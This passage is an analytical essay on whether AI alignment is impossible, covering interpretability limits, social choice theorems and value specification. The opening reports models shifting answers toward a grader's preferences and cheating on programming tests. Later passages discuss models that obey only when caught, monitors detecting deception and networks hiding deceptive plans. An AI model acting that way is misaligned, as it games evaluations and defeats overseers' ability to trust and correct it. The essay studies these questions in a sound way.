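The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. Someone who saw only the 9 per cent figure might have concluded that the model valued honesty. The researchers also tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. After training that encouraged it to cheat on programming tests, its average shift towards the grader's preferences rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

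These results apply only to the tasks the researchers tried, and the versions of o3 had not received the safety training that a model normally gets before release. The documents may also have favoured one party in a way nobody noticed. But the results count against Arvan's claim that no research can distinguish a model's motives until it misbehaves in the world. The two motives predicted the same behaviour only while the grader and the developers agreed, and the researchers could set up cases where the two disagreed.

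The method does not rule out a model that follows its developers only until 2030. It also does not distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid modification. Both would change their behaviour when the grader's preferences changed. But they should behave differently if they believed the grader could no longer affect them, so testing them with another pair of opposite beliefs, that the grader can or cannot still affect them, might distinguish them.

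## The argument that neural networks can never be fully explained

When a model's behaviour fits several motives equally well, researchers can look inside the network for further evidence, but that evidence is worth much less if nobody can explain it. Pessimists about interpretability make three claims, and a reader could accept any one of them while rejecting the other two. The first is that no explanation of an advanced system can be both accurate and simple enough for a person to grasp. The second is that many explanations fit the same network equally well, so none of them is *the* explanation. The third is that a good explanation may exist but take too much computation to find.

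### Accurate explanations that people can understand

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it is both "100% accurate and comprehensible". He argues that an unrestricted superintelligence will make some such decisions, but he exempts narrow systems, such as a program that plays tic-tac-toe. A 2026 summary of one of his talks, the Lifeboat Foundation's *Roman Yampolskiy — AI*, makes the broader claim that systems near or above human level are "inherently unexplainable".

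Yampolskiy's main example is a bank's network that uses a hundred facts about an applicant to approve or refuse a loan. A complete explanation would list all hundred facts and the network's weights, and nobody would learn much from it. An explanation that mentions only the two most important facts is easy to follow, but it omits the other 98, which also affected the decision. He concludes that making an explanation clearer always makes it less accurate.

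A short statement can be accurate if it answers a narrower question. A bank can check the claim "If the applicant earned $3,000 more and nothing else changed, the network would approve the loan" by running the network again with the higher income. The claim leaves out most of what the network did, but it is still true. Yampolskiy's conclusion depends on requiring an explanation to include everything relevant to the decision. Under the slack test, the argument rules out complete short explanations but not useful ones.

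Yampolskiy supports the argument with a fact about compression. There are 2^*N* strings of *N* bits but only 2^*N* − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. He treats a decision and the model behind it as one long string, and infers that some decisions have no short explanation. The counting is correct, but it covers all possible strings, most of which are random, so it cannot show whether a particular network has a short description. A trained network learned from data full of regularities, so it is not a typical string. Engineers often shrink networks with little loss of performance, which suggests that much of the detail is dispensable.

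Yampolskiy also pairs decisions with mathematical statements and explanations with proofs. Gödel showed that some true statements are unprovable, so Yampolskiy infers that some decisions are unexplainable. He admits that the pairing need not preserve meaning. He also confuses how a network reached a decision with whether the decision was right. A network computes each output in a finite number of arithmetical steps, and a list of those steps proves that it gives that output, so Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent us from explaining how it reached the decision. We may be unable to prove that the decision was right, but that is also true of many decisions by judges and doctors.

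His second claim is that even when an accurate explanation exists, no human may be able to understand it completely. Parents tell small children that a stork brings babies because the children could not follow an explanation involving DNA. Yampolskiy expects a larger gap between a superintelligence and adults, and predicts that people will be unable to understand concepts that require an IQ above 250, because nobody has scored that high. But IQ scores rank people against one another and do not measure how difficult a concept is. People also use writing, computers and division of labour to understand things that no individual could hold in mind at once. These objections weaken the argument but do not show that people can understand every concept.

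### Thousands of explanations of one small network

Researchers often explain a network's behaviour by looking for a circuit, a part of the network that they propose as the mechanism, and then working out what each piece computes. Others start with a candidate algorithm and search the network for it. In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues tested whether either approach leads to a single answer, using networks small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation.

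One of the networks computed XOR, a function of two yes-or-no inputs that returns "yes" if exactly one input is "yes". One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is "yes" and that they are not both "yes". Another is to check whether the first is "yes" and the second "no", or the other way round. The two methods always give the same result, so it is impossible to tell from the network's answers which one it uses.

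Examining the inside of the network still left many possible explanations. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent ways to assign a logical operation to every neuron, which makes about 45,500 explanations in all. When they started from candidate algorithms instead, they found another 159 perfectly fitting mappings between an algorithm and parts of the network.

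Some of this freedom arises because a neuron outputs a number, and someone has to decide which numbers count as "yes". Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are "no", 0.5 when one is "yes" and 1 when both are. A researcher who counts only numbers above 0.7 as "yes" will conclude that the neuron computes "and", while one who counts everything above 0.3 will conclude that it computes "or".

The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the networks grew, but fell as networks learned more tasks. This makes it hard to predict how many explanations a language model would have, since language models are vastly larger than these networks but also learn vastly more tasks.

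### Matching any algorithm to any network

Researchers often test whether a network implements an algorithm by replacing some of its activity in one run with activity from another. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it adds the first two, then adds the third to the subtotal. The researcher runs it on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6, then copies the activity that supposedly holds the subtotal from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now answer 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. The proportion of replacements that give the predicted answer measures how well the algorithm fits the network.

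Networks rarely store a subtotal in one neuron, so researchers first use an alignment map to translate the activity into new coordinates. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if this map can be as complicated as researchers like, they can match any network perfectly to any algorithm that gives the same outputs. The proof's main conditions are that different inputs produce different activity in each layer, and that the activity in each layer could lead to any of the possible outputs.

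If every input produces a distinct pattern of activity in the network, a powerful enough map can identify the input from that pattern and calculate the subtotal itself. After a swap, it can insert whatever activity makes the network give the required answer. The researcher then credits the network with a calculation that the map performed. Similarly, a codebreaker who invents the codebook after seeing a message can decode it into any text of the same length.

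Sutter and colleagues confirmed this on language models whose parameters were still random. The task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name. An untrained model cannot do this, yet with a powerful enough map, 100 per cent of the swaps gave the answer the algorithm predicted.

The problem disappears if the map must be linear, meaning that each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. But evidence is growing that networks store some information in ways a linear map would miss. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because a simple map may miss a real algorithm, a complicated one may show an algorithm that isn't there, and they see no principled way to balance these two risks.

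The same experiments suggest a way to make progress. As a language model's training continued, a simpler map was enough for a perfect match. The simplicity of the map can be evidence, even though a perfect match proves little by itself. The theorem is about unrestricted maps, so it does not show that researchers who limit their maps can never identify a network's algorithm.

As a further precaution, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and checking that the finding is clearly stronger in the trained one. This is needed because many interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even of networks with random parameters. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Analysis methods that were standard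 at the time identified parts of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the huge number of comparisons.

### Alternative neurons in real language models

Méloux's experiments used toy networks, but a similar question arises for real language models. The interpretability company Goodfire gave the model Qwen3-32B a riddle about *The Lion King*, and it correctly answered "Scar". When the researchers removed 18 of its neurons, it answered "Simba". The probability of "Scar" was 24 per cent, compared with 91 per cent when they removed 18 random neurons from the same layers. The chosen neurons clearly matter, but the demonstration did not show whether all 18 were needed or whether removing others could have had the same effect.

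Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, investigated this in three smaller models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each question required two steps. For example, to say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. For each question a model could answer, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activity with what it had been when the model was asked only for the first step. The model then ranked the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", above the final answer in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing the activity of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

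Twelve neurons have 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough for Yavuz to test them all. A few neurons were usually enough to switch the answer, and the smallest subset that did so contained between one and eight, depending on the model and the question. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each switch the answer alone.

Such alternatives were rarer when the model was confident. Yavuz measured confidence by subtracting the model's score for the intermediate answer from its score for the correct one. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the difference was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was larger. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the results, and the confident cases may have differed in other ways, so the pattern needs confirmation.

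An analogy with voting may explain this. If a motion passes by a single vote, any one supporter could have defeated it by switching sides. If it passes by a wide margin, defeating it takes a large group, and two such groups are likely to overlap. The effects of the neurons Yavuz studied roughly added up, as votes do, so the separate subsets need not be rival mechanisms. A list of each neuron's contribution would account for most of the subsets' effects.

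A second experiment found a more serious problem. A smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the correct answer by 27 per cent, and the same neurons also mattered for new questions. Zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The model relied on the selected neurons, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city. When Yavuz replaced their activity on one capital question with their activity on another, almost nothing changed, because their activity was nearly the same for every question. A researcher who had only set the neurons to zero might have mistakenly concluded that they store facts about capitals.

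Such checks gave better results for the neurons in the two-step experiment, because those neurons had much less effect on unrelated questions. But overwriting them with activity from an unrelated question also weakened the correct answer, so part of their effect was just disruption. Yavuz's results all concern groups of 12 preselected neurons in small models, and do not show how many mechanisms a whole model has.

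### The cost of finding a circuit

Even if everyone agreed on what makes a good circuit, finding one might take too much computation. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) classifies many questions about circuits by computational difficulty. It studies multilayer perceptrons, simple layered networks that also form part of every transformer. The table gives some of the results.

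| Question about a network | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Can some set of at most *k* neurons reproduce the output for one given input? | NP-complete |
| Can some set of at most *k* neurons reproduce the output for every input? | Believed to be harder still |
| Would removing some set of at most *k* neurons change the output for one given input? | NP-complete |
| Which neurons respond strongly to one list of inputs and weakly to another? | Easy |
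| Which circuit reproduces the output for one given input and contains at least one neuron known to be indispensable to it? | Easy |
| Does the output survive the removal of any neurons from a given set? | Manageable if the set is small |

The hard questions generally remain hard for networks with few layers. Accepting an approximate answer does not help much either. If NP-hard problems have no fast solution, then no fast method can always find a circuit as close as one likes in size to the smallest one.

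A researcher can easily find a circuit with one indispensable neuron by removing neurons one at a time until the network's output changes. The circuit consists of the last neuron removed and all the neurons that still remain. It can reproduce the original output, but not without that last neuron. For a network with a million neurons, this takes at most a million runs. The circuit may contain many superfluous neurons, but it gives the researcher a working part of the network and a known way to break it.

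Adolfi and colleagues think this helps explain the mixed record of practical tools. One well-known tool goes through a network's components and removes each one that makes little difference. It is well suited to finding circuits with *some* indispensable parts, so its results are often interesting, but it is unlikely to find the smallest circuit. Finding a circuit that works for every input is harder still, which also helps explain why a circuit that matches the network on a researcher's examples often fails on others.

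Yavuz could search exhaustively because a set of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets (last row of the table), whereas a set of 40 has more than a trillion.

Worst-case results do not show that trained networks are hard cases. Adolfi and colleagues accept that some trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but think the evidence so far is against it. They still write that intractability "should not paralyze" efforts to interpret networks, because people can ask easier questions whose answers are useful. Researchers can also translate the NP-complete questions into logic problems that existing programs can often solve in practice.

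### Whether an explanation has to be unique

An event can have more than one correct explanation. If a car won't start, the owner may say that someone left the lights on, a mechanic may say that the battery is flat, and a chemist may say that a reaction has run its course. They are describing the same event at different levels.

Anyone explaining a network also has to choose a level of detail. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that researchers must choose what to treat as the smallest unit of a circuit, and that different methods of analysis can yield different circuits for the same behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, quote a maxim by Dmitry Vaintrob: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." They add that the right way to measure precision depends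 on the purpose. Steering a model roughly in one direction requires less detail than guaranteeing that it will never do something.

The question "What is this network really doing?" is therefore ill-posed until someone specifies a level and a purpose. Some precise questions can still be answered without an agreed description. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) tests whether two networks work in the same way without saying what that way is. Sun and Toneva make variants of each network by altering parts that do not affect the behaviour of interest. If the two networks work in the same way, the internal activity of one network's variants should resemble that network no more than it resembles the other.

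Sun and Toneva first tried the method on 600 networks that determine whether a list of ten numbers is a rearrangement of the numbers 1 to 10. The networks were based on six hand-written programs, of which four sorted the list and two used counting to look for repeated numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity among the sorting programs was 0.43, compared with 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. The method also separated two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, that complete sentences about John and Mary. Other researchers had already found that the two families use different circuits for this task. But Sun and Toneva relied on those earlier analyses to decide which parts of the language models they could alter, so the method does not yet replace the search for circuits.

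A second reply is that people should judge explanations by whether they help predict and control a network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes this view, and Méloux and colleagues discuss it as a possible response to their results. An experiment can decide between two explanations that make different predictions, and if they make the same predictions about every input and intervention, it makes no practical difference which one an engineer uses.

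This reply is only partly reassuring about safety, because two explanations may agree in every case researchers have tried and disagree in a new one. People want to explain AI systems partly to predict behaviour in situations they cannot test, where the choice of explanation could matter most.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two sources of rival explanations. Sometimes the evidence is too weak to choose between them, and researchers can respond by restricting which explanations they accept, for example by preferring simpler ones. In other cases, the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour, and researchers need more targeted interventions. Some parts of language models, for instance, take over when others are disabled, so the correct explanation includes both mechanisms.

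Researchers can also state their assumptions and test them, as *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) recommends. For instance, an experiment that copies activity from one run of a network to another supports a claim about a mechanism only if the parts under study include every route by which the network produces the behaviour, the copying does not activate a normally dormant route, and the measured score captures the behaviour of interest.

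Lin and Liu give an example of an assumption that failed a test. A sparse autoencoder splits a network's activity into many "features", which researchers hope are the network's true building blocks. Patrick Leask and colleagues compared a larger and a smaller autoencoder trained on the same model. They found that about a third of the larger one's features were missing from the smaller one, and that some of the larger one's features were combinations of the smaller one's. At least one autoencoder had therefore not found the complete set of building blocks.

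Such assumptions often go unstated. Lin and Liu examined ten well-known interpretability papers and found that none had a section setting out its assumptions, although six discussed some of them. A wider check of thirty papers, based on their abstracts, found no such section either. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, so the figures do not show how common the omission is. But researchers can test the assumptions, and so reduce the number of rival explanations.

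### Concepts that people may be unable to grasp

None of these replies helps if a network relies on ideas that no human mind can hold. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these "alien concepts", meaning concepts that matter to a network's computation but cannot be translated into terms people understand. They conjecture that such concepts are rare or absent, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In the strong form of the principle, humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, given enough time, good explanations and tools such as external memory. The weak form covers only most of the important behaviour.

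Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that interpretability needs the weak form, because researchers could make little progress if they were unable to understand most of a network's concepts. They do not argue that either form is true. Yampolskiy's claim contradicts only the strong form. He argues that people will be unable to understand *some* of a superintelligence's decisions, which could be true even if they understood most of its decisions.

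The conjecture is modelled on the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope that minds above some threshold are universal in a similar way and can understand any explanation. Nobody has yet defined that threshold. The analogy also has a weakness, because simulating a system is different from understanding it. A clerk with pencil and paper could work through every step of a program without learning what it was for.

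There is some evidence that people can learn concepts from machines. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself to play far better than any human, and showed examples to four grandmasters. All four then got better at solving positions that involved these concepts. This is encouraging, but chess has simple rules and a clear measure of success, and the researchers had chosen concepts they expected to be teachable.

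The disagreement resembles the one over McGinn's claim that humans can never explain consciousness. Neither side has a theory of which concepts a human mind can form, so neither the optimistic conjecture nor its denial passes the permanence test. But safety may not always depend on the answer. People could in principle rely on a computer-checked proof about a network without understanding all of it, as they already can with Alpöge's 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

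### Where interpretability stands

In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues write that people decide how a model learns but not what it learns, and that methods for understanding models have fallen behind the models' abilities. They call this lag the "interpretability gap" and warn that it may widen as models grow. The methods have made progress, though. In the mid-2010s, researchers inspected neurons by hand to find ones that tracked things like quotation marks and line length. By mid-2024, they were using sparse autoencoders to extract features from models with billions of parameters.

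Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current methods are adequate for the dangerous failures that behavioural tests miss. One of their open problems is how to tell when safety requires understanding a model's mechanisms. They also warn that a partial or mistaken explanation can create false confidence. Yavuz's experiment on capital cities shows how that could happen, since the selected neurons had passed several standard checks.

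The survey describes six approaches to interpretability, and only one, "ambitious interpretability", aims at complete understanding. Researchers taking the other five work on specific safety tasks, study how abilities develop during training, trace behaviour back to its causes, have models report on themselves, or automate the analysis. A proof that nobody can *fully* explain a neural network would therefore mainly set back the ambitious approach.

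Some critics claim more broadly that in almost every realistic future, interpretability will not noticeably improve safety. A defender can rebut this claim by describing a reasonably likely future in which interpretability does help, without having to show that this future is the most likely one.

People might be able to detect deception without following every neuron. A mechanic can predict how the pressure in a tyre will change on a hot day without tracking any molecules, because pressure and temperature follow laws that don't refer to individual molecules. If deception is also a large-scale pattern, a monitor might need to recognise only a handful of high-level processes as a model writes each word. Nobody has shown whether networks divide so neatly into levels.

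Critics also point out that a network could in principle hide a deceptive plan as securely as a cipher hides a message. Someone might build such a network on purpose, but ordinary training finds only programs that a network can learn through many small adjustments, and there is reason to doubt that these often include unbreakable ciphers. The critics would need evidence that training tends to produce such networks, not only a proof that they can exist.

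Time may be a more serious problem than any permanent barrier. Powerful systems could arrive before anyone has methods reliable enough to check them, even if such methods are possible. Whether that happens depends on how quickly research on building these systems and research on checking them advance, so no impossibility theorem can settle it.

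## The argument that human values cannot be specified

Tests and probes can show whether a model does what people want only if someone can say what that is. Some critics doubt that a machine could ever acquire human values, and others doubt that the term "human values" refers to anything definite enough for that.

### Two ways to make a machine moral

The philosopher Matt Lutz argues in Persuasion's *AI Alignment Is Impossible* that AI systems may become powerful enough to kill everyone, and that people would then be safe only if the systems cared about them. He fears indifference more than hatred. For example, a system that needed land for a solar farm might flatten Phoenix, Arizona, because it didn't see harm to the residents as a reason not to.

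Lutz argues that an AI could not acquire a moral sense by working out moral facts by thinking, and that people could not train it to have one by rewarding good behaviour and punishing bad behaviour.

To argue that reasoning alone cannot make a machine act well, he cites the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who pointed out a gap between what is the case and what ought to be done. Reasoning leads from some thoughts to others, so premises that only describe the world never give anyone a motive to act well. On Hume's account, people get that motive from an innate sympathy for others. A machine without sympathy could recite Immanuel Kant's rule about treating humanity as an end in itself and still not follow it.

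Philosophers still dispute whether reason alone can motivate people. Even if Hume was right that it cannot, it follows only that concern for people must come from something other than reasoning. In humans, that source was evolution. Hume's argument is compatible with training producing this concern in an AI, so Lutz's conclusion depends on his case against training.

That case is the underdetermination argument that Arvan also uses. Punishing a model for demolishing a simulated Phoenix might teach it to spare Phoenix, to spare only simulated cities, or to spare Phoenix but demolish Tucson. Because the number of possible lessons is infinite, Lutz infers that the model could go on to act in any way. The reply to Arvan applies here too, because some lessons may be far more likely than others.

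The same reasoning would rule out raising children well, since a child's rewards and punishments also fit the rule "be kind until you are forty". Lutz makes the comparison himself, saying that young children go to any lengths to avoid punishment until, at some point, they understand the moral instruction. A defender could add that they understand it because they have Hume's innate sympathy, which neural networks lack. This reply is reasonable, but it no longer relies on the point about infinitely many lessons. The child's and the model's experience are both finite, so the difference must lie in what each starts with, and researchers can investigate what a network starts with.

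Developers first train language models to predict vast quantities of human writing, so the models' moral training does not start from nothing. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who thinks this gives models a fairly innate understanding of human values. Lutz could accept that AI can understand morality, since he doubts only that it will care about it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that models also inherit humanlike motivations. If so, they may inherit cruelty and greed as well as sympathy. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), an Anthropic researcher who writes as evhub judges most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones.

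A better argument against training by reward does not depend on counting lessons. In *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) argue that a reward can teach a rule only as a penalty on the violations somebody notices, so training cannot favour a model that always obeys over one that obeys only when it would be caught. They do not claim that every trained model obeys only when it would be caught. For the most important rules, they recommend designing systems so that the model cannot break them.

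### Three people and a circle

Even if a machine could adopt human values, someone would have to decide whose values it should adopt. Suppose three people are choosing how a chatbot should respond to medical questions.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | full answer | short answer | refer to a doctor |
| Ben | short answer | refer to a doctor | full answer |
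| Chloe | refer to a doctor | full answer | short answer |

Each ranking makes sense. Chloe, for example, would rather the chatbot didn't answer, but if it does, she wants it to leave nothing out. Ana and Chloe prefer a full answer to a short one, Ana and Ben prefer a short answer to a referral, and Ben and Chloe prefer a referral to a full answer. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle. Whichever response the developers choose, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative.

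The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that other voting methods have problems of this kind too. If there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, at least two, no rule for turning the voters' rankings into a collective ranking meets all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The collective ranking is complete and never goes round in a circle.
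- If every voter prefers one option to another, the collective ranking puts it higher.
- The collective order of any two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.
- No voter is a dictator, meaning someone whose every preference becomes the collective preference.

Arrow's theorem applies only where people disagree. If Ana, Ben and Chloe all think that a chatbot should never invent a dosage, any rule that respects unanimity will rank inventing one below the other three options. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) also accepts that the theorem does not prevent human welfare from increasing over time.

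### What it costs to drop a condition

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, suggests that Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI systems. He says the theorem results from two constraints: nobody can compare the strength of different people's preferences, and voters must have no incentive to lie. He is right that the theorem uses only rankings, so a designer with more information can avoid it. But Arrow's theorem holds even if everyone is honest, and the constraint about lying belongs to a related theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite.

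A designer can escape the theorem by giving up any one of several requirements.

| What the designer gives up | What becomes possible | The price |
|---|---|---|
| Handling every combination of rankings | Majority voting, if the options lie on one scale and people like them less the further they are from a favourite | It can fail when people disagree about several things at once |
| A definite collective ranking | A lottery, such as a one-in-three chance for each response in the example | The same question can get different answers |
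| Ignoring other options when comparing two | Points for first place, second place and so on | The result can depend on which options somebody lists |
| Using only rankings | Adding up how strongly people feel | Somebody has to put different people's feelings on one scale, and people may exaggerate |
| Having no dictator | A company or a customer decides | Other people's views count only if the decider cares about them |

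Picking a person at random and following their wishes removes the incentive to exaggerate. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) includes this among the rules under which nobody can gain by lying.

Developers of language models already drop one of Arrow's conditions, often without saying so. In the usual method, people compare pairs of a model's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that under ideal conditions these scores rank answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the probability that a randomly chosen judge prefers it to a randomly chosen rival.

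For example, suppose three of five judges prefer a full answer to a short one. Somebody then adds a clumsy rewording of the short answer, which all five judges rank just below the original. Three judges prefer the full answer to each of its rivals, so its average score is 60 per cent. Two judges prefer the short answer to the full one and all five prefer it to the rewording, so its average score is 70 per cent. The short answer now scores higher, although no judge has changed their mind.

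This can easily happen in practice, because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but somebody still has to decide what counts as close. Unanimity can fail too, because a reward model scores every answer with the same parameters. Researchers have constructed cases in which a simple reward model gives the lower score to an answer that every judge preferred.

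It is hard to measure how strongly people feel, because comparisons don't reveal it. If judges split evenly between two answers, they may be almost indifferent or bitterly divided. According to Halpern and colleagues, asking each judge for two comparisons instead of one can be enough, under certain conditions, to work out the mix of views. Even with complete information, we would still have to choose how to combine those views. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to everyone, while another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Adding up the values produces a tie. Multiplying them, which favours broad approval, puts the first answer ahead, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

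### Conflicts within one person's values

Eckersley is more troubled by theorems about populations, in which the conflict arises between principles that a single person may hold. One of them, due to the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, begins with the idea that a large enough number of barely tolerable lives cannot always outweigh a smaller number of excellent ones. In an example with invented numbers, suppose that a million people with a welfare of 100 each are at least as good as any population, however large, in which everyone has a welfare of 3 or less. Then consider three changes:

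1. Raise the million people to 101 and add a huge crowd of people with a welfare of 1, whose lives are just worth living. Nobody has lost anything and the new lives are worth living, so the result is no worse than before.
2. Give everyone a welfare of 2 instead. The million lose a great deal, but if the crowd is large enough, equality and the gains to the crowd make the result at least as good.
3. Raise everyone from 2 to 3, which is plainly better.

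The final population is therefore better than the original million. But everyone in it has a welfare of 3, so it cannot be better. At least one of the four principles must be rejected.

An AI system that gives every outcome a score must therefore violate at least one of them. Eckersley argues that learning the scores from human feedback does not help, because the people who give it have the same conflicting intuitions. He would rather let the system leave some comparisons open. He proves that it must leave at least two in the circle open, because the others would settle a single open one. The system would then need a fallback for when it cannot rank its options, such as waiting or asking a person, though Eckersley admits that none is ideal.

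The theorem shows that any standard we specify will sometimes give a result that many people find unacceptable, but it does not show that specifying one is impossible. "Maximise total welfare", for example, is definite and violates only the principle about the million people. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a standard into a machine while people disagree so much about which principle to give up. The problem matters more for a system that allocates medical care than for one that drafts emails, though Eckersley says the same tensions already affect small decisions by bureaucracies.

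### No stable target, no guarantee and not enough

Großmann claims that alignment has no stable target, that nobody can guarantee it in open-ended use, and that achieving it would not make society safe. Großmann cites Eckersley in support of the first claim.

On the first claim, he adds that human values change. Views about sexuality and acceptable speech have changed within a few decades. People could deal with ordinary change by revising the standard now and then, as they revise laws. Changes that the AI systems cause are harder to deal with. If people who talk to AI every day come to accept machines acting on their own initiative, a system that fails today's standard might pass a later one. Keeping today's standard forever would avoid this problem but would also preserve the standard's mistakes.

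The second claim rests largely on results about how hard it is to check programs and how many failures a low failure rate produces at scale. Großmann concedes that, for a narrow task, developers can state a target explicitly, for example by restricting an agent to a list of approved actions, and may be able to meet it under restricted conditions.

For the third claim, Großmann cites a study in which groups of AI agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. He also cites research on software that sends police to areas where they have recorded more crime. The extra officers then record more crime there, so the software sends even more officers. He acknowledges that none of the studies of groups established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. This claim is about what alignment would achieve, so it could be true even if alignment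 were easy to define and guarantee.

### Agreeing on a process

Alignment can have a target even when people disagree about values. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel argues that the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to discover the true moral principles. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling propose aligning AI with the principles that a fair process produces. They reject two common targets, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", because they think both give too little guidance and fail to take seriously the need to justify an AI system's actions to the people it affects.

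Großmann finds this more plausible than looking for a single correct set of values, but replies that it only moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. People also disagree about processes. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine whether affected people or ethics experts should decide. But moving a problem can make it easier. For example, neighbours who will never agree about where a boundary lies may still agree to let a court decide.

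*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies of one such process, with 2,508 participants. Some participants chose a principle for an AI system without knowing what their own position would be, an idea that the philosopher John Rawls called the veil of ignorance. They chose principles that gave priority to the worst-off more often than participants who knew their positions, and more often endorsed their choices on reflection. The studies show that people can carry out such a process. They also partly support Großmann, because the choice of process affected which principles participants favoured.

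In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that present methods do not meet Gabriel and Keeling's standard. They examine crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and training on written principles, and conclude that where people reasonably disagree about morality, none of these gives a controversial answer enough justification or political legitimacy. Their criticism is of current practice, and a better process might meet the standard.

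### Questions that need a decision

The question "Is this system aligned with human values?" fails the fixed-question test because it has no definite answer until somebody chooses a standard. Two people could agree about everything the system does and will do and still answer differently because they judge it by different standards, and no further research on the system would resolve their disagreement. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) similarly describes the task as choosing a principled way to combine people's feedback, not finding one true preference.

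"Does this system follow the standard its developer published last June?" is a much better question, provided the standard is clear enough for people to recognise a violation. Großmann gives a good reason to fix the standard in advance. Suppose an AI system in 2000 had invented the transformer, as its developers would have wished. If transformers later caused serious harm, someone who judged only by results could call the system misaligned in hindsight. Almost any failure could then count as misalignment, so calling it that would not help explain why it happened.

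An argument that nobody can align AI with *everyone* does not show that nobody can align it with a particular standard, though a system that meets a standard may still be bad because the standard is bad. Vinding points out in *Is AI Alignment Possible?* that some people think there should ideally be no sentient beings in the future, while others think there should be a very large number. No machine could satisfy both groups, so we don't need Arrow's theorem to show that AI can't be aligned with everyone.

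### What one person wants

Vinding argues that even one person's wishes, which might seem the simplest standard, cannot in principle determine with any precision what a machine should do. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether an observer could infer a person's wants from behaviour. Vinding's objection is more fundamental, because he denies that the person has a complete set of wants to infer.

Vinding reasons that the world contains far more detail than a brain can represent, so nobody can have precise preferences about all of it, or about every dilemma that will ever arise. Our ancestors of ten million years ago had no view on space colonisation, and people today have none on states of consciousness they cannot conceive of. A brain scan would not reliably reveal the missing preferences either, because a little new information can reverse a person's view. Vinding used to be a classical utilitarian,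 who weighs happiness against suffering, but became a negative utilitarian, who gives priority to reducing suffering, after encountering arguments he had not considered.

The point about information does not establish this on its own, because a short rule can cover unlimited cases. Someone who has learned to add can add numbers they have never seen, and someone who always prefers less suffering has a preference between worlds too large to imagine. Vinding also needs the premise that real people's values do not follow such a rule, which is very plausible, since most people hold several rough principles that sometimes conflict and revise them when a hard case comes up.

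A machine might avoid the difficulty by asking the person about each case as it arises, so the preference wouldn't have to exist beforehand. This would work well for choosing dinner, but less well for a choice that the person could understand only after a long explanation, because the machine would write the explanation and the wording might determine the answer. A system much more capable than its user would probably run into many such choices.

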